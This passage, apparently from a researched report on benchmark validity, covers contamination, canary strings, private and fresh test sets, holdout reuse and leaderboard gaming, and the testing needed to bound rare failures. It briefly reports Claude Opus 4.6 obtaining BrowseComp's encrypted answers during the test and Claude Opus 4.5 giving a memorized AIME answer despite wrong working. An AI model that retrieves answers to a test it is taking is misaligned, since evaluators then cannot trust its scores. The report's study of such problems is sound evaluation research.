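|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The result for Olmo 3 is the weakest of the three. Halfway through training there was no difference on the mysteries without duplicates, and part of the final lead came from the clean model getting worse.

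The contamination rate used in the experiment is also questionable. It comes from simple programming tasks, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR mysteries in Olmo 3's data. Applying the rate to 125 mysteries at once meant that murder mysteries made up 5 per cent of the training set. The experiment shows what contamination at this level can do, but not how much contamination has raised any published MuSR score.

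Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains "shallow generalization" because they extended to new items from the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. The evidence against transfer to related benchmarks is thin. For MuSR, the related benchmark was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent, close to the 24 per cent expected from guessing, so a real improvement might not have shown up in the score. For the logic puzzles, the related benchmark was a set of science questions. For MBPP, it was another programming benchmark, HumanEval, and training on semantic duplicates raised that score from 55 to 67 per cent. The gain on unseen mysteries is well supported, but it is unclear whether it would carry over to other reasoning tasks.

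### Deleting the copies and retraining

Word-for-word copies of test items seem to explain much less. Kim and colleagues studied how far benchmark scores depend on the vocabulary of the training text. They selected the 20% of a web collection whose word frequencies best matched seven benchmarks and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens of it. It scored 4.13 points higher on those benchmarks than a model trained on randomly chosen documents.

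Leaked test items could have caused the difference, so Kim and colleagues deleted every document that shared a 13-word run with any of 303,139 benchmark items. This removed 0.13 per cent of 630 million documents. They then repeated the selection and retrained both models from scratch. The lead was still 3.40 points, 82 per cent of the original. They also tried keeping the original training data and dropping the test items that had matches, which left the lead practically unchanged.

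They conclude that contamination does not explain the gain, but the experiment supports this only for copies that share 13 consecutive words with a test item. A filter using that rule would have removed about 6 per cent of the semantic duplicates of Codeforces problems in Olmo 3's data and almost none of the semantic duplicates of MBPP problems. Selecting documents by a benchmark's vocabulary could even bring in more semantic duplicates. Idahl and colleagues ran a similar check, with the same limitation, on their translated text. They trained models with and without an overlap filter and also found that copies did not explain their models' higher scores.

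The two lines of evidence are compatible. Verbatim copies of test items are rare in filtered web text and account for little of the average score, but training text with content similar to a benchmark's can raise the score considerably.

### Rewritten and fresh test items

Outside evaluators usually cannot search a model's training data, but they can test for contamination by rewriting the test items. If the model has memorized the original wording, its score should fall. *CleanScore* (2026) found that this method misses between about half and all of the effect of contamination. In one case, a model scored slightly higher on the rewritten items even though it had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked ones. A model that has learned how to solve an item can often solve the rewritten version too, so the two scores stay close.

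Writing new items takes more work but gives a cleaner comparison. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). At Scale AI, people wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Other people solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers differed. After further checks and matching the size of the numerical answers to GSM8K's, they kept 1,205 problems, which they called GSM1k.

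The new and old problems seem equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones.

Some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some models had partly memorized those problems. Phi-2 dropped by six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

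Zhang, Da and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that seeing the test problems made no difference. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

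The later experiments on Olmo 3 suggest a third possibility, that training on copies of test items can raise scores on every item of the same style. A fresh test in that style, such as GSM1k, can reveal memorized items but not these broader gains. After Olmo 3 was trained on copies of half the MuSR mysteries, its scores on both halves rose by more than 20 points. Its score on the unseen half was less than one point below its score on the other half, so a comparison like the one between GSM8K and GSM1k would have shown almost no sign of a problem.

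### Training on the test task

Legitimate training can raise a model's scores on every item of a given style. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test's format or subject during training. For example, a developer might add exam-style questions to the pretraining data or choose a mixture of text because it improves benchmark scores. They regard this as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models unfair.

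Developers can also select web pages for their similarity to benchmark questions. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to recognize documents resembling the training questions that accompany nine benchmarks. They used it to help select pretraining text, then tested their models on benchmarks that included some of those nine. This method doesn't require any test items to appear in the training data.

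To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They separated the models trained before November 2023 from later ones, because reports on models from around that time begin to mention such practices. They then fitted the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

where C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the level of log C below which a model only guesses, and r is the accuracy from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

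The researchers then trained every model on the same additional questions for each test and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage of the newer models shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved far more than newer ones, which had apparently already been trained on many similar questions.

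Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested whether memorized items could explain the newer models' advantage. On ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by the probability a model assigns to the text of each possible answer, the advantage was about one point or less. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple-choice exams in the style of MMLU, it rose to between 11 and 12 points. Memorized questions would probably have helped in both forms, so the newer models seem to have been better at taking multiple-choice exams. After older and newer models had equal practice, the advantage almost disappeared.

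Their correction is therefore to train every model on the same task data, enough to even out earlier differences, before comparing scores. This does not require access to the original training data, but evaluators have to pay for the extra training and find suitable examples, which do not exist for many tasks. Evaluators also have to be able to train the models, which rules out many commercial systems.

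The corrected score measures how well a model performs after practice on the task, which is useful for comparing pretraining methods. Someone who wants to use the model as it is needs the uncorrected score, provided the work resembles the test. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own study, noting that developers may reasonably aim to include every common task in the training data. A model trained this way could be very useful even if it generalized poorly to unfamiliar tasks, but its benchmark scores would be weak evidence of how well it handles them.

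### What developers disclose

Readers need to know how much of a benchmark was in the training data to interpret a model's score, but most developers do not report this. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined the main language models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine developers provided enough information to judge the overlap. Four of them had open training data that others could check, and five had published their own figures and methods. The survey did not assess the quality of those methods, so a developer could pass it with a filter that misses paraphrases.

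OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of the nine. The company had reported no contamination in its results on Codeforces problems. But Zhang, Klyman and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems tried and none of the more recent ones.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied a stricter criterion for reporting overlap between training and test data. They checked the documentation of 41 open-weight and open-source releases, with a cutoff in August 2026, and none met it. The criterion covers all relevant evaluations, so figures for a few selected benchmarks did not count. Llama 3.1 failed, although it had passed the earlier survey. Open training data, which would have satisfied the earlier survey, was not enough. Because the criteria differ, the fall from nine to zero does not show that developers have become more secretive.

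Islam and Zaman found some evidence that openness declined in other respects. They compared 24 pairs of successive releases on 24 criteria for openness about pretraining. The later release met fewer criteria in 11 pairs and more in six.

Developers may not account for an overlap between training and test data even after another developer has disclosed it. When *SlideChat*, a model that answers questions about microscope images of tissue, was released, its developers acknowledged that its training data overlapped with a public test set and reported results on a cleaned subset. According to *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), developers of several later models used the full test set and presented the results as performance on unfamiliar data, without mentioning the overlap. For at least two of those models, every case in the test set also appeared in the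 training data.

Publishing training data can also make a developer look worse than its competitors. Researchers could find copies of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data only because AI2 had published that data, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. They expect training sets at the largest companies to contain more semantic duplicates, since those sets are larger and often include text that developers have deliberately used models to rephrase.

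## Keeping test sets secret, replacing them and limiting their reuse

Keeping test items secret helps to make a score valid, but it does not seem to keep a test set useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 barely distinguished the leading models any more. The few with private items did no better than the rest. Secrecy can prevent leaks, but repeated use also makes a test set less useful. Developers keep the model versions that score well, so their choices gradually fit the particular items, even if nobody outside the testing organisation sees them.

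### Marker strings and encryption

A marker string, or canary string, is a long random code that test builders put in every file containing test items. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, used one in 2022, and many later benchmarks included the same string, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. Because the search does not depend on the test's wording, it would catch a translated test that still contained the code, which an overlap filter would miss.

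The method fails when someone copies a question without its marker string, or when a developer chooses not to filter. For its Gemini models, Google looks for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering on marker strings. The post's author considers this weaker, because Google can only search for benchmarks it has thought of. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it also finds questions that have lost their marker. The commenter would still have preferred to use both methods.

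Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, so their training data must have included documents containing it. Those documents were not necessarily test items, because people also put the string in blog posts about AI evaluation.

Anthropic removes training documents that contain marker strings, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model and its tests. It also removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, or that had more than 40 per cent of their 20-token sequences in common with a test. Reworded questions from the mathematics competition AIME still got into the training data, along with official solutions and model-written answers.

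One of these questions asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The answer is the sum of the probability's numerator and denominator in lowest terms. The correct probability is 27,904/32,768, or 109/128, which gives 237. Claude Opus 4.5 miscalculated the probability as 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but it still answered 237. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had memorized the answer.

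Builders can also publish test items in encrypted form, so that a program collecting web pages for training finds only meaningless characters. This prevents accidental training on the items but doesn't keep them secret, because everyone who runs the test must be able to read them. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained the encrypted answers to the web-search benchmark BrowseComp while taking the test.

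An agent with web access can therefore find answers during a test even if its training data contained none. Disconnecting it is no solution if the test measures web search. BrowseComp-Plus, which Anthropic also used, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents that people have checked. Every model searches the same material, and the benchmark's builders control what it contains. But this collection may be easier to search than the whole web, so the score is a less reliable guide to performance in real use.

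### Private test sets and who can see them

A third party can keep the test items to itself, run the test and publish only the scores. Epoch AI does this with nearly all of FrontierMath's problems. When Epoch tests a model that runs on its developer's computers, the questions still reach those computers, though the answers do not. A developer that stored the questions could work out the answers or pay someone to do so.

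FrontierMath's funding raised a different problem, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see most of its questions, and Epoch AI tests OpenAI's models on it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 questions at the core of the benchmark, and has access to the questions and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch acknowledged that it had not communicated this clearly enough, and some of the mathematicians who wrote questions had raised concerns. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI received many of the questions and solutions before it announced its o3 model. A verbal agreement prohibited the company from training on them.

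Even under such an agreement, a company can see which areas of mathematics the problems cover, prepare its models for those areas, and test every new version on the real problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, but outsiders have no direct way to confirm this.

The holdout set allows an indirect check, because an unfair advantage should produce a higher score on the problems OpenAI has seen than on the holdout problems. But a small holdout can reveal only a large advantage. With 50 problems, the margin of error is 12 percentage points for a model that solves a quarter of them.

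### Items newer than the training data

A test item written after a model's training data was collected cannot have been in that data. LiveCodeBench therefore collects programming contest problems along with their dates, so evaluators can limit each model's test to problems published after its training cutoff. LiveBench regularly replaces some of its questions with new ones.

A recent example is the 2026 American mathematical olympiad, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 per cent and the previous version scored 69.3 per cent. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) points out that the exam opened on 21 March, after the model's cutoff, and concludes that this rules out contamination. The date does rule out copies of the exam if the stated cutoff also covers post-training, which often uses newer material than pretraining. However, the training data could still include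 older problems that have the same solution. The olympiad also has only six problems, so the gain of 27 percentage points is worth fewer than two problems.

New test items arrive slowly. An evaluator who wants a margin of error of about four percentage points at 80 per cent accuracy needs about 400 problems. If contests produce 50 suitable problems a month, collecting them takes eight months after the training cutoff, and by then the developer may have released another model. A fair comparison of two models requires testing both on the same problems, all newer than both cutoffs, because the difficulty of contest problems can change from month to month.

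### Items generated from templates

A program can produce new test items immediately by changing the names and numbers in a template, so a memorized answer is no longer correct. But the versions are semantic duplicates, and a model that has trained on a few can learn the method for all of them.

In Akhtar and colleagues' study, the 14 benchmarks with templates did not hold up significantly better or worse than the 46 without. With only 14 benchmarks in one group, this comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

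### How a test set wears out without a leak

Researchers seldom keep a test set in a "vault" until the end of an analysis, the ideal that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes.

If researchers fix k models before seeing any scores, the largest error on n test items grows only with the logarithm of k. Adaptive choice, in which a model depends on earlier scores, can do much more damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the two orders of magnitude:

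models fixed in advance: √(log k / n)

adaptive choice, in the worst case: √(k / n)

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how adaptive choice can inflate a score on a test with yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50 per cent.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of these sheets give.

With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random sheets, the best sheet will score about 52.6 per cent by luck. The roughly 500 sheets kept in step 2 beat 50 per cent by about 0.6 points on average. A majority vote combines these small advantages, and the final sheet scores about 61 per cent, although the person submitting the sheets has seen only scores and no answers. The final sheet contains no knowledge of the subject and would score 50 per cent on new questions.

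Researchers can overestimate a model's accuracy in good faith if they test it on the same holdout set they used to choose its inputs. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no model could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst selected 500 measurements that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a model. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63 per cent because the analyst had used that set to choose the measurements.

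A test whose questions have many possible answers is somewhat safer to reuse than a yes-or-no test of the same length. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case error from reuse shrinks as the number of possible answers grows, up to a point.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both papers from 2015 propose ways to reveal less about the test set each time someone uses it. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a model's average result on the training set with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it reports only the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the holdout result with a small random error added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops reporting results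 once the budget runs out.

Suppose an analyst asks m questions, and at most B of them concern models that overfit the training set. To keep every answer within τ of the truth, except with probability β, the holdout set needs a size of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × √B

ignoring a smaller logarithmic factor. The number of questions appears only in a logarithm, so the analyst can ask a huge number of them as long as few reveal overfitting.

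Because its constants are large, the proof requires about 17 million holdout examples for 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, an error of ten percentage points and 95 per cent confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants for direct use. In their simulation they used a threshold of four percentage points and less noise than the proof requires, and 10,000 examples were enough to prevent the overfitting. When they made 20 of the measurements informative, the analyst still found a good model.

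Thresholdout needs training data from the same source as the test set, and language-model benchmarks often lack such data. Its proof also works with other preliminary estimates, so a benchmark's public items could replace the training set.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a competition. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so participants cannot learn from small fluctuations. For k submissions, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

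(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The table compares this with an ordinary leaderboard for 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The middle column shows how much the attack with random answer sheets would inflate a score. The last column comes from Blum and Hardt's inequality, with the margin that gives the smallest error.

| Submissions | Inflation on an ordinary leaderboard | Guaranteed limit on the Ladder's error, at 95% confidence |
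|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 10,000 | 31 points | 24 points |
| 1 million | 50 points | 26 points |

The Ladder's guarantee is loose. For 1,000 submissions, its limit on the error is twice the error that the attack causes on an ordinary leaderboard. But the limit hardly grows with the number of submissions, whereas a million random submissions would be enough for a perfect score on an ordinary leaderboard. In Blum and Hardt's simulations of the attack, the Ladder's actual error stayed small.

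The Ladder assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items required can grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. It produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, because little overfitting had occurred. They suggest one reason is that a participant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the last one is in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

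### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet images for almost ten years, so they could use ImageNet to measure how much damage reuse does in practice. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure closely, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the original labelling instructions.

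Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83 to 72 per cent. Chance could not explain drops this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point.

The ranking of the models hardly changed, however. Their scores closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

so a model that was five points ahead on the original images was about 5.5 points ahead on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. They lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images, where each point of improvement on the old test was worth about 1.7 points on the new one.

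They conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest candidate images, the scores returned almost exactly to their original level. The result agrees with the comparisons of public and final rankings on Kaggle. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls both findings deeply surprising, given how often researchers had reused the data.

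One likely reason is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* shows that a test set can support many more comparisons when the models are similar, because each additional score then reveals little new information.

The evidence comes from image models and competitions, where many teams worked separately and each made a limited number of attempts. A large company, however, can test many versions of one model and publish only the best result.

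### Private trials on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a language model that scores 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them. Users keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed test to memorize.

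Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies nevertheless had an advantage because they could test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same three months. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

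To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and made the models in these experiments.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It also objected to a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, saying the researchers had chosen the amount of variation between versions arbitrarily. The paper is inconsistent about the size of this effect, since elsewhere it gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests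 and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

How much luck raises the best score depends mainly on the number of votes. The intervals for the two identical copies imply a standard error of about 10.5 points. If a company tested 27 identical versions with that error, the best would score about 21 points too high on average. With 50 versions and a standard error of five points, it would score about 11 points too high, which matches Arena's estimate. Both increases are well below 100 points, but the smaller standard error requires several times as many votes.

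Fresh votes remove this luck. If a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena (2025), as the leaderboard was then called, marks the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after the release. The policy allows every company to test multiple versions. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit, such as three versions at a time, and for every score to be published.

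When a company chooses a version of its model because it suits Arena's voters, new votes do not remove the effect of that choice. Arena considers this choice useful because it helps companies find their best model, which is reasonable if the voters want the same things as the model's other users. Meta went further with Llama 4 by entering what the leaderboard's operators called "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

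Companies also receive prompts and votes from the leaderboard, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. The researchers also fine-tuned a model with and without Arena data, keeping the amount of training the same. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, was 23.5 per cent without Arena data and 49.9 per cent when Arena supplied 70 per cent of the training examples, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result does not show the same gain with human voters. The experiment still shows that training on one style of prompt can raise a score substantially without any test item leaking.

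### What secrecy buys

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are too close together to tell apart and near the highest score yet reached. They measure this with an index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best models:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and a benchmark counts as highly saturated from 0.7 upwards. By this measure, 43 per cent of benchmarks up to two years old were saturated, and 55 per cent of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent factors when several were analysed together. Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

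The figure of 29 out of 60 depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop very large test sets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, so a benchmark with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. If its best model scores 90 per cent and its fifth-best 88 per cent, the index is 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 items, the standard error would be a tenth as large and the index practically zero. When the researchers used the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same saturation category out of five.

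The way the index is calculated also makes larger test sets look less saturated, because more items mean a smaller standard error. This probably explains part of the study's other consistent finding, that larger test sets saturate less.

The comparison of public and private benchmarks is weak evidence on its own, because only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95 per cent interval for the true share of saturated private benchmarks would run from 15 to 85 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with secrecy delaying saturation. Any effect is probably small, though, because a hidden test still becomes too easy as models improve at the task itself. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 87 per cent on the lower tiers of FrontierMath, where almost all the problems are private.

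Keeping a test set secret makes it less likely that a model has already seen the answers. A score of 95 per cent on a properly guarded test is therefore much better evidence that the model can solve such problems than the same score on a public test.

The price of secrecy is that outsiders cannot look for mistakes, such as those that Epoch AI eventually found in FrontierMath.

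## How much testing it takes to bound rare failures

Ruling out rare failures takes far more test items than measuring an average score. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 333. Lowering that limit to one in ten million takes about 30 million trials without a failure. A chatbot with more than a billion users probably handles that many requests in about half an hour.

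Suppose two medical assistants each give a good answer to 99 per cent of questions. The first one's mistakes are all harmless, such as an outdated brand name. The second recommends a dangerous dose once in every 1,000 answers. On a test of 500 questions, both will score about 99 per cent, with a standard error of less than half a point. The second assistant has a 61 per cent chance of giving no dangerous answer during the test, so even someone who read every answer could easily miss the difference.

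### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of failure in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3 / n

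If the failure rate were any higher, the test would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3. A developer who expects one failure therefore needs about 47 million trials to support a limit of one in ten million. If the developer changes the model to remove the fault, the earlier trials count for the new version only if the change caused no new failures.

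A model also needs a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in ten million, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 million trials without a failure. At one in 100 million, the chance is 74 per cent.

### Failures at the scale of use

OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and reported 1.2 billion that September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each user makes ten requests a week and one request in ten million fails, weekly failures would have risen from about 900 to about 1,200. The number of people harmed can therefore grow without any change in the model.

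The table shows how many failures a week would still be possible after a test that found none. It assumes that the trials are a random sample of users' requests, which benchmark questions are not.

| Clean trials | Limit on the failure rate | Possible failures among 12 billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (as many as SWE-bench Verified) | 1 in 167 | 72 million |
| 14,042 (as many as MMLU) | 1 in 4,700 | 2.6 million |
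| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 36,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1,200 |
| 36 billion | 1 in 12 billion | 1 |

The relationship in the last row holds for any volume of use. To show that a given number of requests will produce at most one failure on average, a developer needs three times that many trials without a failure.

Generating 30 million answers would cost an affordable $300,000, at 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens. Grading them reliably is harder. A grader that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms for people to review. If the grader also misses half of the real failures, finding none in n answers limits the failure rate only to 6/n.

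### Results from safety engineering

Engineers faced this problem decades earlier with software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

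Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli studied data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as its programmers removed bugs. By extrapolating the trend, they estimated that reaching the rate a flight system needs would require removing 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

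Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

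They also calculated what a clean test says about the future. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and the system runs for a time t₀ without failing, then

probability of no failure for a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The formula also works for requests. After 30 million trials without a failure, the odds of getting through the next 30 million requests without one are even. At 12 billion requests a week, those 30 million would arrive in about 25 minutes.

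Other evidence can justify more confidence, but usually not enough. Suppose a company has built n systems with the same development method, and all of them met their reliability target. Assuming no prior knowledge, the probability that the next one will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92 per cent after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a failure-free test helps, but not dramatically. They concluded that nobody could establish extreme reliability for complex software before it went into use.

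Littlewood and Strigini revisited this conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found it still valid, even though faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, the main doubts become whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available.

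### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a rare case in which evidence on this scale now exists. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and the rule of three gives

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death, just to show that driverless cars are no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years, because it requires about 96 deaths. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common, a few million clean miles would be enough.

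Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project and runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58.

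Three crashes are enough for a firm conclusion because the difference is so large. The 95 per cent interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.002 to 0.03 crashes per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.21. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found a smaller reduction. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

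The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and its total mileage is slightly below Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Showing that the death rate is a tenth of the 2013 national rate would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. Quartz (2026) reported that the total had passed 220 million miles in March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million a quarter. At that pace, reaching 2.75 billion would take another 12 years. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the record is weak evidence about safety on other roads.

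These miles come from running the taxi service, so Waymo could not have collected them before release. The company decides whether a new software version is ready by using a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It then checks that argument against the record on the road. That record combines many software versions, so applying it to the latest one assumes that the updates have not introduced a serious new fault.

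### Searching for failures

Testers can search for a failure instead of waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. People or programs can try many prompts, keep the ones that come closest to producing a harmful behaviour, and alter them until one produces it. A search of a few thousand attempts may find a failure that a random sample of millions would miss.

A search that finds a failure shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the search may find prompts so unusual that no user would enter them. It may also miss failures if it alters the wrong part of the input or gets stuck before reaching the worst one. A search that finds none therefore sets no limit on the failure rate unless the testers know how likely their method is to find a failure that exists.

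### Oversampling risky requests

Testers can keep a link to the failure rate by testing some kinds of request more heavily than others and then correcting for it. They divide the requests into groups, measure the failure rate in each, and weight it by how often users make such requests:

overall failure rate = sum over all groups of (share of requests × failure rate in the group)

Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns the dose of a medicine, and only these requests can lead to a dangerous answer. With 30,000 clean trials on such requests, the failure rate within the group is below one in 10,000. The overall rate is then below

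1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million

The testers have reached the same limit with a thousandth of the trials.

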